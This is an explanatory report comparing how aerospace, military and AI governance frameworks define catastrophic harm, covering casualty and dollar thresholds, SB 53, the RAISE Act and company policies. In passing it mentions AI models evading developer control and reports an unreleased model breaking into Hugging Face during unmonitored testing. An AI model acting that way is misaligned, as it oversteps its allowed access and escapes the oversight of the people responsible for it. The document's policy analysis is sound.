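| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost work day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

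A hazard goes into the most severe category for which it meets at least one criterion. A fire that could destroy a $12 million drone is therefore catastrophic even if it could not hurt anyone. Monetary loss includes repairs, replacements, clean-up, the cost of injuries, environmental liabilities and known fines. The definition does not list income that other people lose while a system is down, which could be most of the cost of a large cyberattack.

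The top category starts at one death and has no upper limit. This suits an engineer who wants to flag every hazard that could kill somebody, but it doesn't help compare a hazard that could kill one person with one that could kill a million.

Assessors use a risk matrix to combine the severity category with one of five levels of likelihood, from "frequent" to "improbable". A catastrophic hazard never rates below medium unless the designers eliminate it, and training and protective equipment don't count as elimination. But in the "improbable" row, which generally means less than one in a million, catastrophic, critical and marginal hazards all rate as medium. An improbable explosion that would kill a ship's crew gets the same rating as an improbable accident that would cause one sailor to miss a day's work. Most catastrophic risks are improbable, so the matrix usually doesn't distinguish them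 from much less severe risks that are equally unlikely.

The category still affects what engineers do. For catastrophic and critical hazards, the Department of Defense advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The standard may change again. According to 2024 slides published by NDIA, a defence industry association, a working group had found 62 gaps in it.

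### Severity classes for airliners

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US airliners, also gives each severity class a maximum probability. A manufacturer lists the aircraft's failure conditions, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and works out what each would do to the aircraft and the people on board. Conditions with more severe effects must be rarer. The limits in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) are average probabilities per flight hour.

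| Class | Effect on passengers | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from a goal for the whole aircraft, which the International Federation of Airworthiness gives as less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion per hour.

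Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours before it retires, for a total of 60 million hours. A catastrophic failure condition at the limit of one occurrence per billion flight hours would be expected to occur 0.06 times, so it would probably never happen. But if all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would have about six accidents, even though an assessor who looked at each condition separately would expect none.

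The maximum allowed probability per hour is 100 times lower for the catastrophic class than for the hazardous class. One death at the hazardous limit therefore has the same expected loss per hour as 100 deaths at the catastrophic limit (1 × 0.0000001 = 100 × 0.000000001). This ratio suits a mid-sized airliner reasonably well, but the limit is the same for an aircraft with 500 passengers as for one with 50, because the catastrophic class, like the military category, has no upper bound.

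The FAA treats these numbers as guidelines and does not usually accept a calculation alone as proof. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, however reliable the part. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests for emergency lighting and some other evacuation equipment, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to estimate the probability of a failure's effects. Nobody can test every state that complex software might enter, so developers may instead follow a controlled process for specifying, building and checking it. This process must be more rigorous when a possible malfunction would be more severe.

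Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They would like AI regulation to do the same, but they point out that developers lack the complete blueprint of a model's internal logic needed to prove such a guarantee. Aviation's approach to software may therefore be easier to adopt. It requires an estimate of how bad a malfunction would be, but not of how often it would happen.

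Even so, the system depends on choosing the right severity class. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a false reading from one sensor could cause a flight-control function called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had classed unintended activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The ban on single failures that could be catastrophic therefore did not apply. Crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 killed 346 people. In 2020, Congress passed an aircraft certification law that called for manufacturers to clearly document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them, and the FAA's 2024 guidance follows that instruction.

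### Expected casualties from a launch

Rockets fail far more often than airliners, and they can fall on people who have nothing to do with the flight. The FAA limits the risk to these people in Part 450, its rules for commercial launches and re-entries. Part 450 has covered all such licences since March 2026 (FAA, 2026). The limits below come from the government's online copy of the rule, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*.

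The main measure is expected casualties, where a casualty is a death or a serious injury. For a single failure over a uniformly populated area, the calculation is:

expected casualties = probability of failure × casualty area × population density

The casualty area is the area where falling debris would kill or seriously injure anyone present. Suppose a rocket has a 0.01 probability of failing over a district with 100 people per square kilometre, and its debris has a casualty area of 100 square metres. That area is 0.0001 square kilometres, so it would contain 0.01 people on average. Multiplying this by the 0.01 probability of failure gives 0.0001 expected casualties.

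This equals the limit for the general public, an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. A real analysis adds up many such products, one for each way the rocket could fail and each place the debris could land. It also includes explosions, toxic releases and blast waves that travel far enough to break windows.

A second limit protects individuals by requiring that no member of the public face more than a one in a million chance of becoming a casualty in a launch. Suppose the only person living under a rocket's path is a farmer with a 1 in 20,000 chance of becoming a casualty. The expected number of casualties is 0.00005, half the collective limit, but the farmer's own risk is 50 times the individual limit. For people working at neighbouring sites, the individual limit is ten times as high as for the public and the collective limit is twice as high.

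Both limits apply to one launch at a time. The FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. If each one reached the collective limit, they would cause an average of one casualty a year. Someone living near a launch site who faced the maximum individual risk from 100 launches a year would have a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death or serious injury. An annual limit, like the NRC's for people living near reactors, would account for the number of launches.

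### Why the FAA added a conditional measure

Expected casualties can look small either because a failure would do little harm or because a failure is unlikely. A rocket with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing would meet the collective limit even if each failure caused one casualty on average. For a new rocket, that probability might be little more than a guess.

Part 450 therefore includes a measure called conditional expected casualties, which is the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens. The calculation is the same but leaves out the probability of failure. In the example of the district, this gives 100 people per square kilometre × 0.0001 square kilometres = 0.01. That is ten times the FAA's limit of 0.001, even though the same launch exactly met the limit for expected casualties.

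Operators have to check every reasonably foreseeable failure in every significant period of flight, and the worst result has to be within the limit. Suppose 99% of a rocket's failures would drop it in the ocean, with 0.00001 conditional expected casualties, and the other 1% would turn it towards a city, with 0.05 conditional expected casualties. The average over all failures is about 0.0005, which would be within the limit of 0.001, but the figure for the turn towards the city is 50 times the limit.

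The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) lists two other ways to comply that let an operator fly a rocket that exceeds the limit. One is to show that the rocket is reliable enough, which is difficult without many previous flights. The other is flight abort, in which a flight safety system ends the flight before the rocket can reach people, for example by destroying the rocket.

The conditional measure also determines what standard, if any, that safety system must meet. The FAA's older rules required a highly reliable system on every guided expendable rocket, whether it flew over a city or an empty ocean. Part 450 requires a system that meets the stricter of two standards if the result is above 0.01, and one that meets the less strict standard if the result is between 0.001 and 0.01. Below 0.001, the rule against high-consequence events does not require a system, though the FAA's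 *High Consequence Event Protection* (2021) says an operator may still choose to use one to meet the other safety limits.

Flight abort can also cause harm, because destroying a rocket scatters debris. Operators must therefore set abort limits so that ending a flight does not create more collective risk to the public than letting it continue. They must also allow for the delay before the abort system acts and the possibility that it fails.

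The conditional measure is still an average, so, like expected loss, it does not show the spread of possible outcomes. The FAA's guidance discusses exceedance curves, which it calls risk profiles, as an alternative way to comply.

In November 2026 the FAA proposed clarifying when operators must abort a flight. Another proposal would let operators account for a spacecraft breaking up when they assess whether an uncontrolled re-entry could cause multiple casualties. *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), an article from the law firm Wiley, gives 9 December as the deadline for comments and predicts a wider overhaul of the rules in 2027.

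### Maximum probable loss

Launch companies must also be able to pay for the damage they cause. The FAA works out how much insurance each one needs from a figure called the maximum probable loss. For claims by the public, this is the largest loss with at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. For damage to government property, the cut-off is 1 in 100,000.

In terms of an exceedance curve, the FAA picks a likelihood and reads off the amount of harm. Suppose a launch could cause three different losses to the public:

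| Loss | Probability |
|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| $80 million | 1 in 1 million |
| $3 billion | 1 in 100 million |

The expected loss is $2,110 (2,000 + 80 + 30), and insurance for that amount would be almost useless after an accident. The maximum probable loss is $80 million, which might consist of ten casualties at an assumed $5 million each and $30 million of damage to buildings. The calculation therefore requires a price for a death or serious injury.

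The $3 billion accident does not affect the maximum probable loss, because its probability is below the cut-off. The maximum probable loss would be the same if that accident cost $3 trillion. If the accident were ten times as likely as the analysts thought, the maximum probable loss would jump from $80 million to $3 billion. US law would still not require that much insurance, since it caps the requirement at $500 million for claims by the public.

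A cut-off is reasonable for insurance, since no company can insure itself against everything. It would be a poor way to measure catastrophic AI risks, because much of the concern is about unlikely but extremely harmful outcomes. Nobody could reliably tell whether such an outcome had a probability of 1 in 1 million or 1 in 100 million, yet with a cut-off between the two, the result would depend on which it was.

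### Loss of crew and the Space Shuttle

For flights with people on board, NASA estimates the probabilities of loss of crew and loss of mission. Loss of crew means that at least one crew member dies or suffers a permanently disabling injury. Loss of mission means that the flight fails to achieve its main objectives. In October 2018, a Russian Soyuz rocket failed on its way to the International Space Station. This was a loss of mission but not a loss of crew, because the rocket's escape system carried both crew members to safety.

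Suppose a rocket fails once in 50 flights and its escape system fails in one in ten emergencies. The probability of loss of mission is then at least 1 in 50, while the probability of losing the crew during launch is 1 in 500. The Space Shuttle had no escape system that could save its crew during most of a launch, so the two probabilities were much closer together.

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart during launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought such a loss was. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher estimates coming from working engineers and the lowest from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose only one.

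*Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, killing another seven people. The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost two vehicles, an average of one every 67.5 flights. If the risk on every flight had been 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, it would have been 39%. The record is strong evidence against the managers' figure and fits the engineers' figure well.

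NASA later used a full probabilistic risk assessment, the method used for reactors, to estimate the risk per flight at different stages of the programme. The estimate was about 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. The analysts had the benefit of knowing what had destroyed both vehicles. The early figure may be somewhat too high, because at 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of completing the 24 flights before the *Challenger* accident without a loss would have been only 8%.

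Those 24 flights were weak evidence about which estimate was right, because a Shuttle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster per flight would complete 24 flights safely 38% of the time. But there had been warnings. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets before a seal failed on *Challenger*, and insulating foam had hit Shuttles many times before a piece broke *Columbia*'s wing. Managers came to accept both problems because the crews had come home each time. Near misses can therefore be better evidence of risk than a count of accidents, as long as people do not treat survival as proof of safety.

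The Shuttle managers' estimate of risk was wrong by a factor of about 1,000, entirely because they misjudged the likelihood of a failure. Everyone knew roughly how many people would die if a Shuttle broke up, because the number on board was known. An assessor of AI risk doesn't know how many people a failure would put at risk, so the estimate of impact could be as far off as the estimate of likelihood.

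### Harm that lasts or spreads

None of these measures records how long harm continues. The military standard comes closest, since it distinguishes permanent disability from injuries that only result in lost work days, and reversible from irreversible environmental damage, but it doesn't distinguish a year of disruption from a decade. NASA did not launch another Shuttle for 32 months after *Challenger* and 29 months after *Columbia*, but loss of crew and loss of mission would have been the same if it had resumed flights the following week.

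Part 450 also defines high-consequence events more broadly than it measures them. The FAA's 2024 guidance includes massive toxic exposures, extensive damage to property or the environment, and events that endanger national security or foreign policy. But the test for these events counts only casualties, so a rocket that wrecked an unoccupied power station and left a region without electricity would add little to the measured consequences.

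Aerospace safety measures leave out spreading harm because most aerospace accidents do not spread. The number of people on board limits the deaths in an aircraft, and debris stays where it lands. Engineers can therefore estimate casualties from a casualty area and a population density, without considering whether the first casualties will lead to more. A pathogen or a self-copying computer program has no fixed casualty area, because the number of people or machines it reaches depends on how fast it spreads and when somebody stops it.

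Debris in orbit is an exception. In 2009 an active American communications satellite and a dead Russian one collided, producing about 2,000 pieces large enough to track. Fragments at that height can stay in orbit for decades, and each can hit another satellite and create more. To prevent such debris, Part 450 requires operators to avoid collisions and make sure that leftover fuel or other stored energy cannot blow a rocket stage apart in orbit. The safety criteria do not require them to estimate how many fragments a break-up would produce, how long the fragments would remain, or how many further collisions they would cause.

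## Deaths, injuries and financial loss from AI

A catastrophe threshold is the amount of harm above which a law, company or study calls an event catastrophic. California and New York use the same figures in their laws on advanced AI. Some AI companies have used figures hundreds of times higher, and others give none.

### Thresholds in law

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on such a model "will materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The harm must come from "a single incident"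 in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law requires one of these kinds of conduct in addition to the 50 casualties or the $1 billion. *California's SB 53*, a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, lists them all together as though any one were enough. Under the law, a blackout could kill 500 people without meeting the definition if a faulty model gave bad advice to a power grid's engineers and they approved every step.

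The two amounts are alternatives, and the law has no rule for combining them, so an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither. The law does not define a serious injury or limit how long after an incident a death can be counted. It also does not specify how probable a risk must be to qualify as "foreseeable and material".

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), instead repeats California's definition almost word for word, including "materially contribute" and "a single incident". The law firm Morrison Foerster reads the two definitions as the same in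 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

California also lowered its threshold. It was more than 100 people in an earlier draft, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, and more than 50 in the Assembly's analysis by the time of a hearing in September 2025. The earlier draft also counted damage to "rights in money or property", while the final law counts only damage to or loss of property.

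Developers in both states must report some incidents that fall far below these amounts. If a loss of control over a model injures one person, the developer must report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The catastrophe threshold mainly determines which risks developers have to plan for and assess.

The European Union's AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI set no equivalent number. They concern "systemic risks", which the Act defines by their significant effect on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and by their ability to spread at scale. The Code names four such risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign the Code set their own risk tiers. Assessors can therefore more freely include harms that have no obvious unit of measurement,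 such as damage to democracy, but two companies could treat the same expected harm differently.

### Company definitions

One of OpenAI's two definitions is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. The definition uses California's thresholds of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. Unlike California's, it doesn't mention serious injuries, but this may make little difference because OpenAI also states that the framework covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

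The other definition sets a much higher threshold. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* from December 2023, gave the same dollar figure but described the number of people only as "many individuals". OpenAI (2026) calls the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The definition may change again, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

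Anthropic no longer uses a number to define "catastrophic risk". The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the term its "plain meaning", with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves the legal definitions to separate documents. However, Anthropic does assess new chemical and biological weapons by whether they could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

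Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, refers to "severe harm" without specifying a number of deaths or dollars.

| | Deaths or injuries | Money | Must be a single incident? | Causal link in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes | AI materially contributes |
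| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property | Yes | AI materially contributes |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No | None given |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No number | No number | No | None given |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No number | No number | No | Risk specific to the most capable models |
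| Google DeepMind (2025) | No number | No number | No | Harm that the model would add |

### Kasirzadeh's objections

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that an AI model "directly caused" and that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Its examples were a death toll in the thousands and damage costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Kasirzadeh (2024) raised several objections to this definition in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*.

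One problem with thresholds for catastrophic AI risk is the lack of justification for choosing thousands of deaths rather than 10,000 or 100,000, or hundreds of billions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions. Kasirzadeh worries that a company could argue for a higher threshold to avoid stricter rules, and wants international groups that include ethicists and economists to justify the numbers.

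Later laws and company policies have not resolved this objection. California and New York both halved their casualty thresholds to 50, but neither law includes a reason for choosing that number. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get enough attention, but that reason would equally justify a bar ten times higher or lower. Anthropic avoided the problem by removing its numbers, which leaves outsiders with less information for judging whether an event qualifies.

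The thresholds also imply very different dollar values for a life. California's works out to $20 million per person killed or seriously injured ($1 billion ÷ 50). If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, its threshold works out to $100 million per person. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13 million in 2023. Lawmakers and companies probably chose round numbers and did not intend to set a dollar value per person, but this supports Kasirzadeh's complaint.

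Kasirzadeh also asks how often the thresholds should be reviewed. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but it doesn't have to do so for the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new AI office can recommend changes to any part of that state's law in its annual reports, which start in 2028.

Any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary. This matters less in the state laws, where crossing the cut-off mostly creates duties to plan and report, than it would in a rule that determined whether a company could release a model.

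The objection to "directly caused" is more serious. Kasirzadeh points out that AI might contribute to a disaster without directly causing it, for example by setting off an arms race that ends in war. Several models, each below the threshold, could also exceed it together, and widespread automation could do gradual harm that no single system is responsible for.

Under the state laws, a model that "materially contributes" to harm can be one cause among several, including a human criminal. New York's earlier bill was narrower because it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The EU's rules on reporting serious incidents are broader than the state laws. They cover harm that AI causes directly or indirectly, and a single death is enough to qualify.

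The single-incident requirement leaves out most accumulated harm. Suppose criminals use one model to commit 100,000 separate frauds of $20,000 each. The total loss is $2 billion, twice California's threshold, but each fraud is far below it. A prosecutor could argue that the frauds form one incident if one gang ran them all, and the law does not settle the question. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar gap. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it covers a capability only if, among other criteria, the danger is immediate or irreversible, which excludes slow, reversible harm.

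Anthropic's current definition is the vaguest, but it comes closest to meeting this objection because it might cover a gradual destabilisation of global systems. The drawback of such a broad definition is that, in an economy that uses AI everywhere, AI will have contributed in some way to almost any disaster. Kasirzadeh also concedes that predicting indirect long-term effects would be enormously complex. Somebody has to decide how large a contribution is "material", because neither state law sets a threshold.

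### Capability thresholds as a proxy for harm

Most company frameworks use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, rather than measured harm to decide when a model needs more protection. The state laws encourage this because they require large developers to explain how they assess whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". The EU Code of Practice also has companies define their risk tiers by capability.

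To set a capability threshold, an AI company starts with a kind of disaster, such as an engineered epidemic. It works out what help an attacker would need, describes a model that could provide it, and designs tests for that ability. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A model that reaches this threshold needs stronger safeguards.

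A company can test a model's capabilities before anyone has been hurt, but capabilities are only an indirect measure of harm, and test scores only approximate capabilities. OpenAI says its tests measure "proxies" and that a high score does not prove that a model has reached a threshold. It combines the scores with expert judgement.

In September 2026, OpenAI gave its Astra model its highest rating for cyber capability, "Critical". According to *Path to Astra*, this means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. The rating is useful for deciding how tightly to guard the model, but it does not indicate whether an attack with Astra would cost $1 million or $100 billion.

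Two models with the same capability can create very different risks, depending on how many malicious users have access to them. Suppose a model gives a malicious user a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack that does $50 million of damage. If 10 malicious users have access, the expected loss is $500,000. If 10,000 have access, it is $500 million. Companies take some account of this when they decide what to do about a model. OpenAI says it considers the scale and probability of harm along with its safeguards, and that it estimates both for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its estimates for manipulation are still at an early stage.

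A capability threshold is also only as reliable as the company's estimate of the model's capability. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing in 2026, OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI has since proposed a measure even less directly related to harm. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it wants companies to share limits based on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. Pachocki acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between companies and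 don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity might work as a warning that a model is becoming more powerful in general, but it doesn't show whether the model is good at chemistry or at poetry.

Anthropic has partly moved from setting safeguards by capability level to quantifying risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed it to pause if it could not put them in place. Anthropic (2026) says that since February 2026 its policy has involved publishing reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. Quantifying risk in terms of harm requires counting deaths, injuries and financial losses.

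### Counting deaths and injuries

Investigators can count direct deaths by using death certificates and other records to decide whether each person died because of the event. They can also calculate excess deaths by subtracting the number of deaths expected in a normal period from the total, as in the earlier example of the hospital group.

Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, shows how much an official death count can differ from an estimate of excess deaths. For almost a year, the official toll was 64. Researchers at George Washington University then estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about five months, and the government adopted their figure. Only the higher figure would have met the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition. Many people had died because the power was out for months and they could not get medical care. A cyberattack on a power grid could kill people in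 the same way.

Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 has the same problem. Governments reported about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, while the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths. An assessor using the comparison would have to choose between figures that differ by a factor of almost three.

Counts of excess deaths include deaths that nobody linked to the event, but they depend on an estimate of how many people would have died anyway. Another research team surveyed households after Hurricane Maria and estimated 4,645 excess deaths, with a range from 793 to 8,498. The method also often misses smaller events. About 59,000 people die in the United States in an average week. Chance alone commonly moves that total by about 240 in either direction (the square root of 59,000), and influenza and heat move it much more. An AI-assisted attack that killed 51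 people in hospitals across the country would pass California's threshold but would not be detectable in the national figures.

Researchers can sometimes find smaller effects by looking only at the places affected. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared US hospitals hit by ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, with hospitals that were not hit. It estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The true toll would be higher because the estimate excludes younger patients. The estimated Medicare deaths over five years of attacks are about as many as California's law requires from a single incident.

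Counting excess deaths over a longer period can lower the toll as well as raise it. Suppose an attack kills 100 very ill patients, 40 of whom would otherwise have died within three months. The count is 100 excess deaths in the first week but only 60 over the full three months, because 40 deaths expected later in that period happened early.

Injuries are harder to add up because they vary so much. California's law counts a serious injury the same as a death. The US Department of Transportation, by contrast, values preventing a serious injury at about a tenth as much as preventing a death. Consider two incidents:

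| | Killed | Seriously injured | People counted under California's law | Total if an injury counts as a tenth of a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident A | 5 | 60 | 65 | 11 |
| Incident B | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Only incident A passes California's threshold, although most people would probably consider incident B worse.

Health researchers often combine deaths and injuries by counting healthy life-years lost, which they call disability-adjusted life years:

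healthy life-years lost = (deaths × years each person would have had left) + (injuries × severity × years each injury lasts)

Severity runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose a chemical attack kills 60 people who would have lived another 30 years on average, and leaves 500 people with lung damage of severity 0.2 for 10 years. The loss is (60 × 30) + (500 × 0.2 × 10) = 2,800 healthy life-years. If an attack on hospitals kills 100 elderly patients who would have lived another 8 years on average, the loss is 100 × 8 = 800 healthy life-years. The hospital attack kills more people, but the chemical attack is 3.5 times as bad by this measure.

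The severity weights come largely from surveys in which people compare states of health, and other people might reasonably answer differently. Some critics also object to counting an old person's death as a smaller loss than a young person's. Better data will not resolve this disagreement about values. An assessor can at least report deaths, injuries and life-years separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

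### How much of the harm to attribute to AI

A total death toll includes deaths that would have happened without AI. An assessor can subtract them, using the same comparison as an uplift study:

harm attributable to AI = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

Suppose that without AI, criminals would carry out two major attacks on hospitals a year, killing 30 people each time. With AI, they carry out three, killing 40 each time. Expected deaths rise from 60 to 120 a year, so half of the 120 are attributable to AI. Of the 60 additional deaths, 30 come from one extra attack of the old size. Another 20 occur because the two attacks that would have happened anyway each kill 10 more people. The last 10 occur because the extra attack is also deadlier.

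This works for a year's total, but it may be impossible to tell which of the three attacks was the extra one. Cancers after a nuclear accident raise the same difficulty. The legal wording makes this easier in one way, because all 40 deaths can count towards the threshold if AI materially contributed to an attack. But the legal total can then be much larger than the harm AI added.

Anthropic's old requirement that the harm "wouldn't have occurred without" the model has a different flaw, because the shares of responsibility it assigns may not add up to 100%. Suppose an attacker gets the same instructions from two AI models, either of which would have been enough. Removing either model alone would not have prevented the attack, so on a strict reading neither caused it. If an attack instead needed both an AI model and a corrupt employee, each is responsible for 100% of the harm, and the shares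 add up to 200%. An assessor who reports a percentage of blame should therefore state which comparison produced it.

The comparison also depends on what "without AI" means. In its tiers for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a novice using its model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date prevents the problem Raman and colleagues warned about, in which each new model looks only slightly riskier than the one before. But a fixed baseline gets harder to test against over time, because researchers have to imagine how people would have managed with tools that hardly anyone still uses.

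California's law excludes risks from information a model provides if that information is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's chatbot, to show that its model added nothing.

### Kinds of financial loss

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a car parts manufacturer for two weeks. The attack destroys equipment and data that cost $20 million to replace. The company loses $100 million in sales but saves $60 million on materials and energy, so the interruption costs it $40 million. It also spends $15 million on security specialists, overtime and legal advice. Its total loss is $75 million.

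The parts maker's customers cannot build cars without the parts and lose $90 million in profit, which brings the total loss to $165 million. A rival picks up some of the orders and earns an extra $25 million, so the loss to the economy as a whole is $140 million. The parts maker's insurer pays out $50 million, but this should not be added to the total because it only changes who bears the loss.

Counting lost sales instead of lost profit would overstate the cost of the interruption by $60 million. Counting delayed sales as lost could also overstate it, because those sales may come back the next month. A fall in the company's share price partly reflects the profits investors expect the company to lose, so adding the fall to those profits counts the same loss twice. Theft and ransom payments move money from victims to criminals, so an economist measuring the loss to society would treat them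 differently from a burned-down factory. The victims have still lost the money, however, and the state laws specifically include theft.

Insured losses are usually the easiest measure of financial loss to obtain, because insurers keep records of claims. They leave out losses to anyone without insurance, losses above a policy's limit, and losses the policy excludes. They also depend on how common insurance is, so an attack could produce a larger insured loss in a rich country than in a poor one even if it did less damage there.

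### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their data by paying the ransom. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya did not involve AI, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a cyberattack that spread far beyond its target.

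| What the estimate covers | Loss |
|---|---|
| The shipping company Maersk | $250–300 million |
| Six large companies, including Maersk | About $2.3 billion |
| Insured losses | About $3 billion |
| Customers of the companies hit | About $7.3 billion |
| Total, according to the White House | More than $10 billion |

The figures for the six companies come from Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Wired, 2018). The largest was $870 million for the drug company Merck, but in court Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Merck's loss could therefore fall above or below a $1 billion threshold, depending on which figure is used.

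*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) estimated the effect of NotPetya on customers by comparing the profits of companies whose suppliers had been hit with those of similar companies whose suppliers had not. The customers lost about four times as much as the companies NotPetya struck directly, so an assessor who counted only the direct victims would have missed most of the damage. Losses were worse for customers with few other suppliers.

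Greenberg reports that Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, confirmed the $10 billion total. There is no public breakdown, so outsiders cannot check how much of it is lost business or how it treats customers' losses. The total is more reliable as evidence that the damage was in the billions than as a basis for choosing between $10 billion and $8 billion. The estimates range from Maersk's losses alone to the White House total, which is more than 30 times larger, and they differ mostly because of whose losses each one includes.

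Insured loss also depends on what policies cover. Some of Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck in 2022 and 2023, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. If the insurers had won, the insured loss would have been smaller even though the damage was the same. Models that predict cyber losses from past insurance claims have the same problem.

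If an AI model had carried out the same attack without human oversight, the $10 billion loss would be ten times the $1 billion threshold in California's law. The attack is often described as the costliest in history, but its losses would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars.

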